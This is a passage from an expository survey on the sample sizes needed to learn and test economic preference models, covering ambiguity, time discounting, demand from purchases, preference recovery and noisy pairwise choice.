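| Max–min | infinite | no number suffices | infinite | no number suffices |

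At ten seconds each, 240 choices take 40 minutes and 5,100 take about 14 hours. An economist who wants a theory that accommodates Ellsberg's choices with ten states would therefore struggle to collect enough data from one person, unless they restrict the theory further.

All three dimensions increase if the analyst also has to learn how the person values money. Basu and Echenique point out that the analyst can avoid this in Anscombe and Aumann's setting, where payoffs are lotteries with known odds. For example, if every payoff is some number of tickets for the same prize, its value is proportional to the number of tickets. Errors in the choices matter more, since the worst-case bound for noisy choices raises the figure from 240 to 4,800.

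The results are for choices between two options. If menu size is limited, a theory learnable from pairs is also learnable from larger menus. With no limit, the conclusions might change, because one choice from a menu of 50 gives 49 comparisons.

Restricting the set of priors can make the max–min theory learnable again. Basu and Echenique note that the dimension is finite if the set is a polytope (a shape with flat sides) with at most a fixed number of corners. In the family of bets above, each corner can rule out only one unbroken stretch of the curve. Someone whose set of priors has two corners therefore can't decline the second, fourth and sixth of seven bets while accepting the others. The analyst has to justify the limit on corners, though, because the theory doesn't include one.

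### Could the experiment have refuted the theory?

The same dimensions matter in the story of Alice, who wants to prove her theory right, and Bob, the editor who suspects her of choosing convenient questions. If she is testing expected utility with ten states, ten questions are enough for Bob to know that some answers would have refuted it. If she is testing Choquet expected utility, she could ask about the 252 even-money bets, and the theory would fit any answers the subject gave. For max–min, she could write a questionnaire of any length that the theory would fit whatever the answers, so a large sample alone can never reassure Bob.

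But three answers can be enough to refute the max–min theory. Suppose Alice offers a subject bet A, bet C, and a bet that pays the average of the two, which is 8, 11 and −3. If a max–min chooser accepts A and C, neither bet has a negative expected value under any of her priors. The average can't have one either, so she must accept it too. A subject who accepted A and C but declined the average would refute the theory. A theory with infinite VC dimension can therefore still be falsifiable, but a long questionnaire is no evidence of a severe test, so an editor needs to look at how the questions relate to each other.

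### Payments over time

Chase and Prasad asked how much data a theory of choice over time needs. Their subject chooses between two plans that list a payoff for each of T periods. She multiplies each payoff by a weight that is lower for later periods, adds up the results, and takes the plan with the higher total.

Exponential discounting, the most common version, multiplies the weight by the same factor γ for each period of delay. People often don't behave this way. Someone might prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Exponential discounting rules this out because the extra 30 days reduce the value of both payments in the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting allows it by making the weights fall steeply at first and more slowly later. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting allows it by applying an additional factor β to everything after the first period.

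| Model | Weight on period t | VC dimension | For 120 monthly payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any decreasing weights | no formula | T − 1 | 119 |
| Exponential | γᵗ | about log₂ T | at most 10 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + αt) | about log₂ T | at most 10 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1, then βγᵗ⁻¹ | about log₂ T | at most 14 |

An analyst could ask, for each pair of neighboring months, whether the subject prefers $99 in the earlier month or $100 in the later one. If the weights can take any decreasing values, each answer depends on a different drop in the weights, so every pattern of answers is possible and the dimension is at least T − 1. Chase and Prasad give an upper bound of T + 1, but the dimension is exactly T − 1, because we can rescale the weights to add up to 1 and the argument for expected utility then applies.

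Exponential discounting has only one unknown, γ, but its dimension still grows because an answer can switch back and forth as γ rises. Suppose a plan pays $40 now, costs $130 in a year and pays $100 in two years. Its value is 40 − 130γ + 100γ², which is negative only when γ is between 0.5 and 0.8. Very impatient people accept the plan for the immediate $40, very patient people accept it for the final $100, and people in between decline it.

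With T periods, the value is a polynomial in γ that changes sign at most T − 1 times. As γ goes from 0 to 1, the answers to m questions can therefore change at most m(T − 1) times, which allows at most m(T − 1) + 1 patterns. Shattering m questions requires 2ᵐ patterns, which soon exceeds this limit as m grows. For 120 months, 10 questions require 1,024 patterns and the limit is 1,191, but 11 questions require 2,048 and the limit is 1,310, so 11 questions cannot be shattered. The other two models also lead to polynomials, and β adds few enough patterns that the dimension still grows only like log₂ T.

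With ε and δ at 5%, the bound without its constant gives 2,440 choices for unrestricted weights over 120 months, at most 260 for exponential or hyperbolic discounting, and at most 340 for quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Allowing for impatience about the present therefore takes little extra data, whereas allowing for Ellsberg's choices with Choquet weights raised the sample size at least twentyfold. The discounting models modify the standard theory with a formula that has one or two unknowns, while the Choquet theory lets the weight of every event vary freely.

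### When the analyst chooses the questions

These sample sizes assume the analyst can't choose the questions. An analyst who can choose them may need only a handful of answers. To learn γ under exponential discounting, they could ask whether the subject prefers $100 next year or $50 now. If she takes the $50, her γ is at most 0.5 and the next question offers $25 now. If she waits, the next question offers $75 now. Each answer halves the range, so after six answers the midpoint of the range is within 0.008 of the true γ. Chase and Prasad prove that for models with one unknown of this kind, the number of answers grows only with the logarithm of the required precision and doesn't depend on T.

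Chase and Prasad also consider an analyst who sees randomly drawn pairs of plans and decides which to ask about. A method called CAL asks only when the values of γ that fit the answers so far predict different choices from the pair. The number of answers it needs grows like log T × log(1/ε), ignoring smaller factors, compared with (log T)/ε for an analyst who records every answer. At an ε of 0.1%, log(1/ε) is about 7 and 1/ε is 1,000. They could prove this only for a distribution they built for the purpose, in which every answer switches T − 1 times as γ rises from 0 to 1. Real questionnaires are unlikely to resemble it.

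The result for freely chosen questions also has limits. It measures error in γ, not in predictions, and a small error in γ can matter a lot over a long horizon. A payment 120 months away keeps 30% of its value with a monthly γ of 0.99 but only 9% with 0.98. A few more questions fix this, since ten further answers make the estimate about a thousand times more precise. Chase and Prasad say the result also covers hyperbolic discounting, but that requires a ceiling on α, because large differences in α barely affect the choices of extremely impatient people. The method also relies on error-free answers, because one early mistake permanently sends the search into the wrong half of the range.

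A subject may also have a reason to lie. Suppose she prefers $50 now to $100 next year, and the analyst will pay out one of her choices at random. If she answers truthfully, the next offer is $25 now, but if she pretends to be patient, it is $75 now. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) studies how many questions an analyst needs when truthful answers must also be in the subject's interest, and gives a method that meets this requirement for learning an expected utility maximizer's probabilities.

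## What can be learned from purchases at given prices?

A shopper chooses from infinitely many bundles at once. In the standard version of this problem, the prices and budget for each shopping trip are drawn at random from a distribution that the analyst doesn't know. The shopper buys the affordable bundle with the highest utility, or the cheapest such bundle if several tie. The analyst sees the prices, the budget and the bundle, and has to predict what the shopper will buy at other prices. The shopper's demand function gives her bundle for every combination of prices and budget. Here ε is the acceptable probability of predicting a bundle that isn't as good for her as the one she would choose.

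### Why unrestricted demand can't be learned

Suppose bread and cheese both cost $1, and a shopper's budget is $5.00 on one trip, $5.01 on another, $5.02 on a third, and so on. On each trip she spends everything on bread or everything on cheese. She could never have afforded a bundle from a trip with a larger budget, so her revealed preferences can't form a cycle, and by Afriat's theorem some increasing, concave utility function is consistent with any such pattern of purchases. There can be any number of different budgets between $5 and $6, so however many purchases the analyst has seen, the next could be all bread or all cheese.

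Beigman and Vohra (2006), in *Learning from revealed preference*, proved that the class of all demand functions isn't learnable from finite samples, because its fat-shattering dimension is infinite. This dimension is like the VC dimension but applies to functions whose outputs are quantities. A class fat-shatters a set of budgets if each budget can be given a threshold such that, for every pattern of above and below, some function in the class has demand clearly on the specified side of each threshold. The dimension is finite for some useful smaller classes, including those that limit how sharply demand can jump.

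### Linear utility

The simplest restriction is that each good has a fixed value per unit, and utility is the total value of the goods bought. Only the ratios between the per-unit values affect choices, so we can scale those values to add up to 1.

Suppose a shop has one kilo each of rice, beans and lentils, and sells any fraction of a kilo. A shopper with linear utility buys goods in order of value per dollar until her money runs out, so she buys a fraction of a kilo of at most one good. With $0.80, she buys all the beans for $0.50 and spends the remaining $0.30 on rice.

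| Good | Value per kilo | Price per kilo | Value per dollar | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 0.5 | $1.00 | 0.5 | 0.3 kg |
| Beans | 0.3 | $0.50 | 0.6 | 1 kg |
| Lentils | 0.2 | $0.50 | 0.4 | none |

The analyst can't see the values but can infer two inequalities from the purchase. The shopper bought all the beans before spending anything on rice, which costs twice as much, so a kilo of beans is worth at least half as much to her as a kilo of rice. She bought some rice but no lentils, so a kilo of rice is worth at least twice as much as a kilo of lentils. If beans fall to $0.40 and lentils rise to $0.60, the analyst can be sure she will still buy beans first, then rice. If beans instead rise to $0.70, the analyst can't tell whether she will start with beans or rice.

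The algorithm of Zadimoghaddam and Roth records an upper and a lower bound on the ratio of values for every pair of goods and tightens them with each purchase. With d goods there are about d² ratios. To keep the total error below ε, the algorithm limits the probability that each ratio causes an error to about ε/d², which takes about d²/ε purchases. This is more purchases than necessary because some bounds follow from others. In the example, the bounds for rice against beans and rice against lentils already imply one for beans against lentils.

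Zadimoghaddam and Roth knew only that the number of purchases must grow at least in proportion to d, and they left the gap open. They could get close to that rate with much richer feedback, in which the analyst proposes a bundle and a shopper who rejects it reveals which goods she finds better value. Balcan and colleagues showed that about d/ε ordinary purchases are enough. For 20 goods and an ε of 5%, d²/ε is 8,000 and d/ε is 400, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A weekly shopper would take about eight years to make 400 purchases and about 150 years to make 8,000.

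In the worst case, no method can learn from many fewer than d/ε purchases. Suppose the budget is $1, rice and one other good cost $1 each, and everything else costs $10. The shopper spends the whole dollar on either rice or the other good. There are d − 1 such trips, one for each good other than rice, and any pattern of purchases is possible because each good could be worth slightly more or slightly less than rice. If most of these trips are rare, the analyst needs about d/ε purchases to see enough of them.

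### Finding the values with a support vector machine

Balcan and colleagues find values that fit the purchases by comparing each purchase with the other bundles the shopper might have bought. With linear utility, the analyst needs to consider only bundles that use up the budget and contain at most one partly bought good. In the example, the actual purchase of 0.3 kg of rice and 1 kg of beans has four such alternatives. The table lists quantities in the order rice, beans, lentils.

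| Alternative bundle (kg) | Purchase minus alternative | What the purchase shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0, 0 | −0.5, 1, 0 | Beans are worth at least half as much as rice |
| 0, 1, 0.6 | 0.3, 0, −0.6 | Rice is worth at least twice as much as lentils |
| 0.3, 0, 1 | 0, 1, −1 | Beans are worth at least as much as lentils |
| 0, 0.6, 1 | 0.3, 0.4, −1 | 0.3 kg of rice and 0.4 kg of beans are worth at least 1 kg of lentils |

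The inequality for beans and rice and the one for rice and lentils together imply the other two. If there are no ties, multiplying each difference in a row by the corresponding true value and adding the products gives a positive number. The analyst therefore needs weights that make this total positive in every row for every purchase.

A support vector machine is a standard method for this kind of problem. Many sets of weights may work, and it picks the one that satisfies the inequalities with the most room to spare. Formally, it finds the shortest vector of weights w such that

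w · (x − y) ≥ 1

for every purchase x and every alternative y.

The number of alternatives can grow exponentially with the number of goods, but the computer only has to check the second-best bundle, because a purchase that beats it by enough also beats every other bundle by enough. Balcan and colleagues show that the second-best bundle differs from the best one only in that some money moves from one good to another, and that the computer can find it in a number of steps proportional to d.

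The same bound on sample size holds when the shop gives discounts for larger quantities or sells only whole items, although the computation may be slow. If the shopper departs from linear utility on some trips, the analyst can still aim for an error within ε of that of the best linear prediction, but the bound then grows like d/ε², as it did for noisy choices between pairs.

### Other utility functions

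With linear utility, the last gram of rice is worth as much as the first. Balcan and colleagues also study three classes that relax this:

- Separable piecewise-linear concave utility lets the value of each good fall in steps. For example, the first half-kilo of rice might be worth more per gram than the rest. Each good has at most κ steps.
- CES utility (for "constant elasticity of substitution") is (Σ aⱼxⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where xⱼ is the quantity of good j. The parameter ρ, which is at most 1, controls how readily the shopper replaces one good with another. Setting ρ to 1 gives linear utility.
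- Leontief utility is the smallest of the ratios xⱼ/aⱼ. The shopper needs the goods in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe.

The table gives the number of purchases needed for each class. The expressions with d leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and n is the number of binary digits needed to write each parameter.

| Utility | Purchases at random prices | Known beforehand at random prices | Purchases when the analyst sets prices |
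|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | d/ε | – | nd |
| Piecewise-linear | κd/ε | Length of each step | nκd |
| CES | d/ε | ρ | 2 |
| Leontief | 1 | – | 1 |

If the analyst knows the length of each step, they can treat the steps as separate goods, which gives a linear problem with κd goods. If they know ρ, the shopper's choices maximize a weighted sum of the known quantities xⱼ^ρ, so only the weights are unknown. Without this knowledge, the utility isn't a weighted sum of known quantities, and the proof doesn't work.

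Zadimoghaddam and Roth's method doesn't require known steps, as long as the value of each good changes gradually. It splits each of the d goods into k equal parts and bounds the ratios between the values of all the parts, so the number of purchases it needs grows like (dk)². More accurate predictions require a larger k.

One purchase is enough to learn a Leontief utility because prices never affect the proportions a shopper buys. If a recipe uses three parts rice to one part beans, she buys them in that ratio at any prices, since she never pays for more of an ingredient than she can use. Her budget determines only how much she can make. Learning the recipe from utility values would take much more data, because the utility of a random bundle depends only on the ingredient that would run out first. Ignoring logarithms, about d/ε random bundles with their utilities would suffice.

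The d/ε figure for CES utility can also be much higher than necessary. If ρ is known and below 1, a single purchase reveals all the values, as long as the shopper doesn't exhaust the shop's stock of any good. If she buys all of a good, the analyst learns only that its value is at least a certain amount.

### When the analyst sets the prices

A shop that can experiment with its prices can choose the most informative ones. To compare rice with beans, the analyst makes everything else too expensive to buy and sets the budget so small that the shopper buys only the better value of the two. With rice at $1 and beans at $0.50, the shopper in the example buys beans. She switches to rice when beans go up to $0.75, and still buys rice when they come down to $0.625. Her value for beans is therefore between 0.5 and 0.625 times her value for rice, and each further purchase halves this range.

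With 20 goods and values of up to 10 binary digits, this takes at most about 760 purchases and finds the values exactly. At random prices, d/ε is already 20,000 for an ε of 0.1%. For piecewise-linear utility, the analyst can also find the length of each step by varying the budget.

For CES utility, two purchases are enough to determine both the values and ρ. Suppose a shopper buys four times as much rice as beans when their prices are equal, and 16 times as much when beans cost twice as much as rice. Doubling the relative price of beans divided the ratio of beans to rice by four, or 2², so 1/(1 − ρ) is 2 and ρ is 0.5. At equal prices, the ratio of quantities is the square of the ratio of values, so rice has twice the value of beans. As before, her budget must be too small to buy the whole supply of any good.

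Zhang and Conitzer, in *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*, study a shopper who wants at most k goods. They use a modified version of this halving search to work out almost exactly how many price lists the analyst needs to post.

In online advertising, for example, prices depend on competitors' bids, rather than being chosen by the analyst or drawn from a fixed distribution. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization* gives an algorithm for linear utility that makes only a limited number of wrong predictions in total, even if an opponent chooses each set of prices after seeing how the algorithm has done so far.

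### Smooth demand without a formula

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these formulas can instead assume that demand is smooth. A demand function is Lipschitz with constant L if a change in prices and budget changes the bundle by at most L times as much. This assumption rules out most of the patterns in the bread and cheese example. Switching from all bread to all cheese when the budget rises by one cent would require an L of about 700.

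Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, use a result of Beigman and Vohra to find how many purchases this takes. If a class fat-shatters a set of budgets with a gap of γ between high and low demand, any two of those budgets must be at least γ/L apart, because demand can't change fast enough between closer ones. With d goods, each combination of prices and budget is a point in d + 1 dimensions, and a bounded region has room for only about (L/γ)^(d+1) points that far apart. The fat-shattering dimension is therefore finite, and the number of purchases that suffice is of order

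(ln²(1/ε) × (L/ε)^(d+1) + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

Here ε is the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles, so the formula isn't directly comparable with d/ε. But it grows much faster as ε shrinks. With four goods, halving ε multiplies the main term by at least 128 but only doubles d/ε. If the analyst also assumes that doubling all prices and the budget leaves demand unchanged, the exponent d + 1 falls to d.

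Demand under linear utility jumps, although Gauthier and colleagues present linear utility as a special case of smooth demand. In the rice and beans example, the shopper buys beans first when they cost $0.59 and rice first when they cost $0.61, and the same switch occurs with any smaller price change across $0.60. Linear utility is learnable because it has few unknown values, not because demand changes gradually.

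### How many purchases would expose an irrational shopper?

A shopper whose purchases satisfy GARP might still not be maximizing any utility function, as there may be too few purchases to show it. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a shopper who departs from the theory. To calculate it, the analyst has to specify how an irrational shopper behaves, and there are endless possibilities. One traditional approach, which goes back to Gary Becker in 1962, considers a shopper who picks at random from the bundles that use up her budget. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, instead judge a theory by comparing how often people pass with the share of all possible behavior that would have passed. They found that this can radically change how successful the theory looks.

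Gauthier and colleagues allow any smooth demand function as the alternative to utility maximization. With enough purchases, every smooth demand function that fits the data is probably within ε of the shopper's true one. So if her true demand is further than ε from every smooth demand function that a utility maximizer could have, probably none of those functions fits the data, and a test that checks whether one does will then reject utility maximization.

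The paper applies this guarantee to GARP, but its proof doesn't establish that GARP has the same power. GARP is more lenient because it accepts any purchases that fit an increasing utility function, even if the resulting demand would jump. As the paper acknowledges, the bounds are also hard to use in practice because the analyst would need to know L and the distribution of prices.

Their simulations test the usual conditions directly. They start with shoppers who spend a fixed share of their budget on each of four goods, then distort these shoppers' demand in a way that no utility function could produce. For each size of distortion, they find the smallest number of purchases at which a test rejects at least 90% of the shoppers. When the distortion is small, testing for utility maximization takes a large sample, while testing for expected utility takes only a modest one. Prices vary more in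 the simulations than they usually do in real data, which makes violations easier to detect.

Real shoppers often pass GARP, while laboratory subjects often fail tests of expected utility. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because GARP can miss small departures from rationality and tests of expected utility may detect negligible ones.

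## Does predicting choices well mean that the preference has been found?

Suppose Ines refuses any commute over 45 minutes, whatever the rent, but on 98% of the pairs a listings site shows her, both commutes are within that limit. A model of her preference with the right weight on commuting time but no limit predicts her choices correctly on all of those pairs. It is therefore wrong on at most 2% of new pairs from the site, which meets a 5% error standard. But it wrongly implies that she would accept a two-hour commute if the rent were low enough. Its accuracy on the site would not help her employer predict whether she would stay after the office moves out of town.

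The error in earlier sections was the probability of a wrong prediction, so rare questions hardly counted. To judge whether the analyst has found the preference, we need a measure that doesn't depend on how often each question comes up. Chambers and colleagues use a distance between preferences. We can think of a preference as the list of all true statements of the form "x is at least as good as y". Two preferences are within η of each other if every statement on either list has a match on the other whose two options differ from the originals by at most η.

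Under the preference without the limit, an apartment with a rent of $100 and a two-hour commute is at least as good as apartment A, which is 20 minutes from work. For this to be true of Ines, we would have to cut the two-hour commute by more than an hour or lengthen A's by at least 25 minutes. The two preferences are therefore far apart, even though they almost always predict the same choice.

Finding the preference does mean predicting choices well. As a fitted preference approaches the true one in this sense, its prediction error falls to zero under any distribution of questions that almost never produces ties.

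### What recovery requires

Chambers and colleagues first consider a person who makes no mistakes and an analyst who decides what to ask. Under their conditions, all the preferences in the class that fit the answers end up close to the true one, so the analyst can pick any of them.

The questions have to be dense, meaning that their options eventually come as close as we like to every possible option and the analyst eventually asks about every pair of those options. Questions from a site with no long commutes aren't dense, so a flexible class could fit the answers with any attitude to long commutes. A formula for the preference can make up for missing questions, so an analyst who knows that someone maximizes expected utility can learn her whole preference from lotteries in one small region, since the same utilities apply everywhere.

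The preferences in the class must also be locally strict, meaning that small changes to the options can break any tie. If two such preferences differ, then for some pair the first ranks x at least as high as y while the second ranks y strictly above x. Chambers and colleagues assume that preferences are continuous, so the second also ranks any option near y above any option near x. By local strictness, the first ranks some option near x strictly above some option near y, and by continuity it does the same for all options close to those two. The two preferences therefore rank the options in opposite order throughout a region of pairs, and a dense sequence of questions will eventually include a pair from that region.

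Without local strictness, ties can fill whole regions. Suppose a renter cares only whether the rent is below $1,000, and out of habit takes the shorter commute whenever two apartments tie. Her choices fit her real preference, but they also fit one in which she cares about the commute when rent doesn't decide, and asking her to choose between more apartments won't show which preference she has.

Continuity rules out a hard limit like Ines's, because a commute one second over the limit can't be drastically worse than one exactly at it. Continuity still allows a penalty that rises very steeply around 45 minutes.

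### Why the class must be closed

A class is closed if it contains every preference that its members can approach. Chambers and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise with an example in which the options are amounts from 0 to 1, here in dollars, and the subject, Bob, always prefers more. The analyst allows every locally strict preference. Among them are those with the utility function uₖ, which falls in a straight line from 1 at $0 to 0 at $1/k, then rises in a straight line back to 1 at $1:

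uₖ(x) = 1 − kx for x up to 1/k, and uₖ(x) = (kx − 1)/(k − 1) above that.

| Amount | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $0.01 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.01 |
| $0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| $0.50 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| $1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the smallest amount in the questions is one cent, u₁₀₀ fits all of Bob's answers, because it rises from one cent to a dollar. But it also gives $0 the same utility as a dollar. If the analyst adds questions about a tenth of a cent, u₁₀₀ no longer fits, but u₁,₀₀₀ does. Some uₖ always fits Bob's answers unless a question includes $0 itself.

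As k grows, these preferences approach one that ranks all positive amounts correctly but is indifferent between $0 and every other amount. This limit isn't locally strict, because it makes $0 as good as 50 cents even though no amount near $0 is strictly better than any amount near 50 cents. The class of locally strict preferences therefore isn't closed.

Asking about $0 wouldn't solve the problem. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Supplement to "Recovering Preferences from Finite Data"*, construct a utility function that fits any finite set of Bob's answers but swings up and down between the amounts he was asked about. Those amounts all have utilities between −0.5 and 0.5, but between each one and the next, the function rises to 1 a third of the way along and falls to −1 at two-thirds. As more questions shrink the gaps between amounts, every amount has some amounts close to it with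 utility 1 and others with utility −1, and the fitted preference approaches indifference among all amounts. An infinite record of answers would identify Bob's preference exactly, but an analyst with a finite record, however long, could still pick a preference that is far from it.

The analyst can discard both uₖ and the wild swings by also assuming that more money is always better. For apartments, the analyst need only assume that an apartment that is both cheaper and closer is always strictly better, without any formula for trading rent against time.

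A sequence of transitive preferences can have an intransitive limit. In Birgit Grodal's example, indifference curves squeeze together near one bundle until, in the limit, they all pass through it. That bundle is then exactly as good as many others, even though those others are not all equally good. Chambers and colleagues get a closed class by weakening transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, y is strictly better than z, and z is at least as good as w, then x must be at least as good as w. An analyst who wants full transitivity can instead assume that each extra unit of a good raises utility by an amount between two fixed positive bounds.

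### Choices that contain mistakes

For data in which people make mistakes, Chambers and colleagues pick the preference in the class that contradicts the fewest observed choices. They call this the Kemeny-minimizing estimator, after John Kemeny, who measured the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs they order differently.

To see why it works, suppose Ines has no commute limit and values a minute at $7. Each question offers her a shorter commute at a price per minute drawn uniformly from $0 to $20. She takes the option she prefers 70% of the time. A rival weight of $9 implies a different answer only when the price is between $7 and $9, which happens in 10% of questions. On those questions, the true weight contradicts about 30% of her choices and the rival about 70%. On all other questions, both weights contradict the same choices. The true weight therefore contradicts 4 percentage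 points fewer of her choices on average, and this difference becomes detectable with enough data.

The argument requires only that she is more likely to follow her preference than to go against it whenever she isn't indifferent. She could follow it 99% of the time on some pairs and 51% on others. Chambers and colleagues prove that the estimator is consistent, meaning that as the sample grows, the probability that it is further than any given distance from the true preference falls to zero. They assume that the analyst draws the options independently from a distribution that covers the whole space and almost never produces ties. The guarantee would no longer apply if, on some pairs, she usually chose the option she liked less.

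This lets the analyst check a theory without assuming it. To test whether someone discounts exponentially, for example, the analyst can fit a much broader class, such as all preferences that favor getting more of a good sooner. If the person does discount exponentially, the estimates will still approach an exponential preference, so estimates that settle on a different preference mean that the person doesn't.

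### Consistency when the VC dimension is infinite

The class of preferences that assumes only that cheaper and closer apartments are better has infinite VC dimension. If each apartment in a list is cheaper but further away than the last, none is both cheaper and closer than another, so the class allows any ranking of them, however long the list. No sample size can therefore guarantee accurate predictions under every distribution of questions, although the estimator is still consistent for this class.

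Both results are true because they have different requirements. For any sample size the analyst fixes in advance, some distribution spreads its draws over far more small clusters of pairs than the sample can cover, and the class allows any pattern of answers across those clusters.

The consistency theorem assumes that the distribution stays fixed as the sample grows. Under that assumption, the clusters only delay convergence, because the analyst eventually sees them all. But the theorem doesn't bound the delay, so an analyst with 500 choices can't use it to work out how close the estimate is.

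### How good must predictions be?

For classes with finite VC dimension, Chambers and colleagues define a quantity, r(η), that connects prediction with recovery. A rival preference at least η away from the true one would contradict a larger share of the person's choices, on average, than the true one does. r(η) is the smallest such difference over every possible true preference and every such rival.

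If a fitted preference's predictions fall short of the true one's by less than r(η), the fitted preference must be within η of the true one. Predictions that good therefore show that the analyst has approximately found the preference. But if r(η) is zero, even perfect predictions don't show this. This happens, for example, when an analyst allows for commute limits but gets all the data from a site with no long commutes.

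The number of choices that suffices is of order

ln(1/δ) / r(η)²,

where the constant multiplier depends on the VC dimension.

A rival weight η dollars away from Ines's true weight gives a different answer on η/20 of the questions. If her error rate is 30% on every question, the rival contradicts 70% of her choices on those questions, while her true weight contradicts 30%, so r(η) is 0.4 × η/20, or 0.02η. But people are more likely to make mistakes when two options are nearly tied. Suppose her chance of choosing correctly is 50% at a tie and rises by 5 percentage points for each dollar between the price per minute and her true weight, until it reaches 100%. Then r(η) is 0.0025η² for η up to $10.

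| Precision η | r, same error rate everywhere | 1/r² | r, more errors near ties | 1/r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 4% | 625 | 1% | 10,000 |
| $1.00 | 2% | 2,500 | 0.25% | 160,000 |
| $0.50 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.0625% | 2,560,000 |

Halving η multiplies the bound by 4 if the error rate is the same everywhere, and by 16 if errors cluster near ties.

The table leaves out the constant multiplier, which is very large. The proof's constants give a figure of about 45 million choices to find the weight to within $2 with 95% confidence, even with the same error rate everywhere. A few hundred would actually be enough. Only the 10% of questions priced between $7 and $9 distinguish a weight of $7 from one of $9, and about 30 answers to such questions usually show which side of a 70–30 split she is on. The general proof also accounts for chance variation in the other 90%, which affects both weights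 equally. For this class, the number of choices actually needed grows only like 1/η with a constant error rate, and like 1/η³ with more errors near ties.

### Bundles and lotteries

In the supplement, Chambers and colleagues calculate a rate for bundles of d goods when the person always prefers more of everything and the class has finite VC dimension, as with CES utility. They assume that her chance of choosing correctly exceeds one half by at least a constant times the distance between the bundles to the power k. If two preferences are η apart, there is a pair of bundles, x and y, that they rank in opposite ways, and the disagreement survives any change to the pair smaller than η. Adding a little of every good to x and removing a little from y doesn't change the ranking, so the preferences also disagree on a small patch of bundles around each. Each patch has a volume of order η^d, so a random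 pair lands in both with a probability of order η^(2d). Allowing for errors, r(η) is at least of order η^(2d+k), and the number of choices that suffices is of order

ln(1/δ) / η^(4d+2k).

With two goods and k equal to 1, halving η multiplies this by 1,024. With four goods, it multiplies it by about 262,000.

These rates are pessimistic because they allow for preferences that differ only in one small corner of the space, whereas preferences that follow a formula usually differ over a much larger area. For expected utility with three prizes and k equal to 1, Chambers and colleagues obtain a bound on the sample size of order 1/η²⁰ in the main paper, so halving η multiplies the bound by about a million. Their proof again counts only a small patch of disagreement around one pair of lotteries.

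But when the utilities of the three prizes change slightly, all the indifference lines tilt. If two sets of utilities are η apart, the share of random pairs of lotteries that they rank differently is therefore proportional to η. That makes r(η) of order η², and the bound falls to order 1/η⁴, the same as for Ines's weight when she makes more errors near ties. The two bounds match because, once we fix the scale of the utilities, three prizes also leave only one unknown number, such as where the middle prize falls between the other two.

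### From the preference to a utility function

Fitted preferences can converge on the true preference while the utilities that represent them approach a constant, as with the rescaled apartment utilities. In later work, the same three economists prevent this by measuring utility in observable units.

For gambles over money, the utility of a gamble can be defined as its certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the person finds exactly as good. If she is indifferent between $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, the utility of that gamble is 40. As fitted preferences approach hers, their certainty equivalents must approach hers too. If the estimates for this gamble approached $45 instead, the gamble would be exactly as good as $45 under the limiting preference. But the limiting preference is her own, so she would have to find $40 as good as $45, which is impossible if she prefers more money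 to less.

For bundles of goods, the Wald representation serves the same purpose. The utility of a bundle is the number u for which the person finds the bundle as good as u units of every good. If she finds four loaves and one cheese as good as two of each, the first bundle's utility is 2.

The estimator that contradicts the fewest choices also recovers these utilities. The proof covers two cases: utilities that never change too steeply, and preferences that stay the same when both bundles are scaled up in the same proportion. It also assumes that her chance of choosing correctly exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin. If the class has VC dimension V, the number of choices that suffices to bring the largest error in utility below η is of order

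(V + ln(1/δ)) / η^(4d).

For utilities that never change too steeply, the proof supports only a rate with η^(4d), not the better η^(2d) stated in the theorem. Recovering the preference over bundles when k is zero involves the same power of η, so with a good choice of units, recovering utilities need not take many more choices than recovering the preference.

These utilities still don't measure strength of feeling. If one analyst measures utility in equal amounts of bread and cheese and another measures it in loaves alone, they will get different but equally correct numbers.

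### Doing without a single utility function

Some questions don't require the analyst to settle on one utility function. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) ask whether a way of dividing goods among several people is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Economists normally answer this with each person's utility function. Chambers and Echenique assume that the analyst has only a record of past choices, and ask whether the division is Pareto optimal for at least some utility functions that fit the record.

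They show that this is true exactly when the division is efficient according to an incomplete relation. The analyst builds this relation from the revealed preferences and an assumption of convexity (roughly, that people like mixtures), and it leaves a pair unranked when these don't settle the order. A division that fails the test is inefficient whichever of the fitting utilities people have, but one that passes might still be inefficient under their true utilities, and the analyst would need more choices to find out.

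## What do noisy choices cost, and how much data does the Bradley–Terry model save?

Suppose a listener prefers song A to song B but picks A only 55% of the time. In ten choices, B will come out ahead about a quarter of the time, so an analyst needs many more to be confident about her preference. If she picks A with probability p, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that A fails to win a majority of Q independent choices is at most

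e^(−2Q(p − 1/2)²).

To bring this down to 5%, the analyst needs about 600 choices when p is 55%, and 24 when p is 75%. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) uses the same calculation, but its last step replaces p − 1/2 with the difference between the two songs' chances of winning, which is twice as large. That gives 150 choices when p is 55%, which leaves about a 12% chance of error. The correct bound is cautious, since an exact calculation gives about 270 choices when p is 55% and 9 when p is 75%.

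Settling all 4,950 pairs among 100 songs separately would take about 3 million choices, at 600 choices per pair. A model that connects the pairs might reduce this number, because a choice between A and B would then also give information about A and C.

### The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option i a score sᵢ, and the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

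P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

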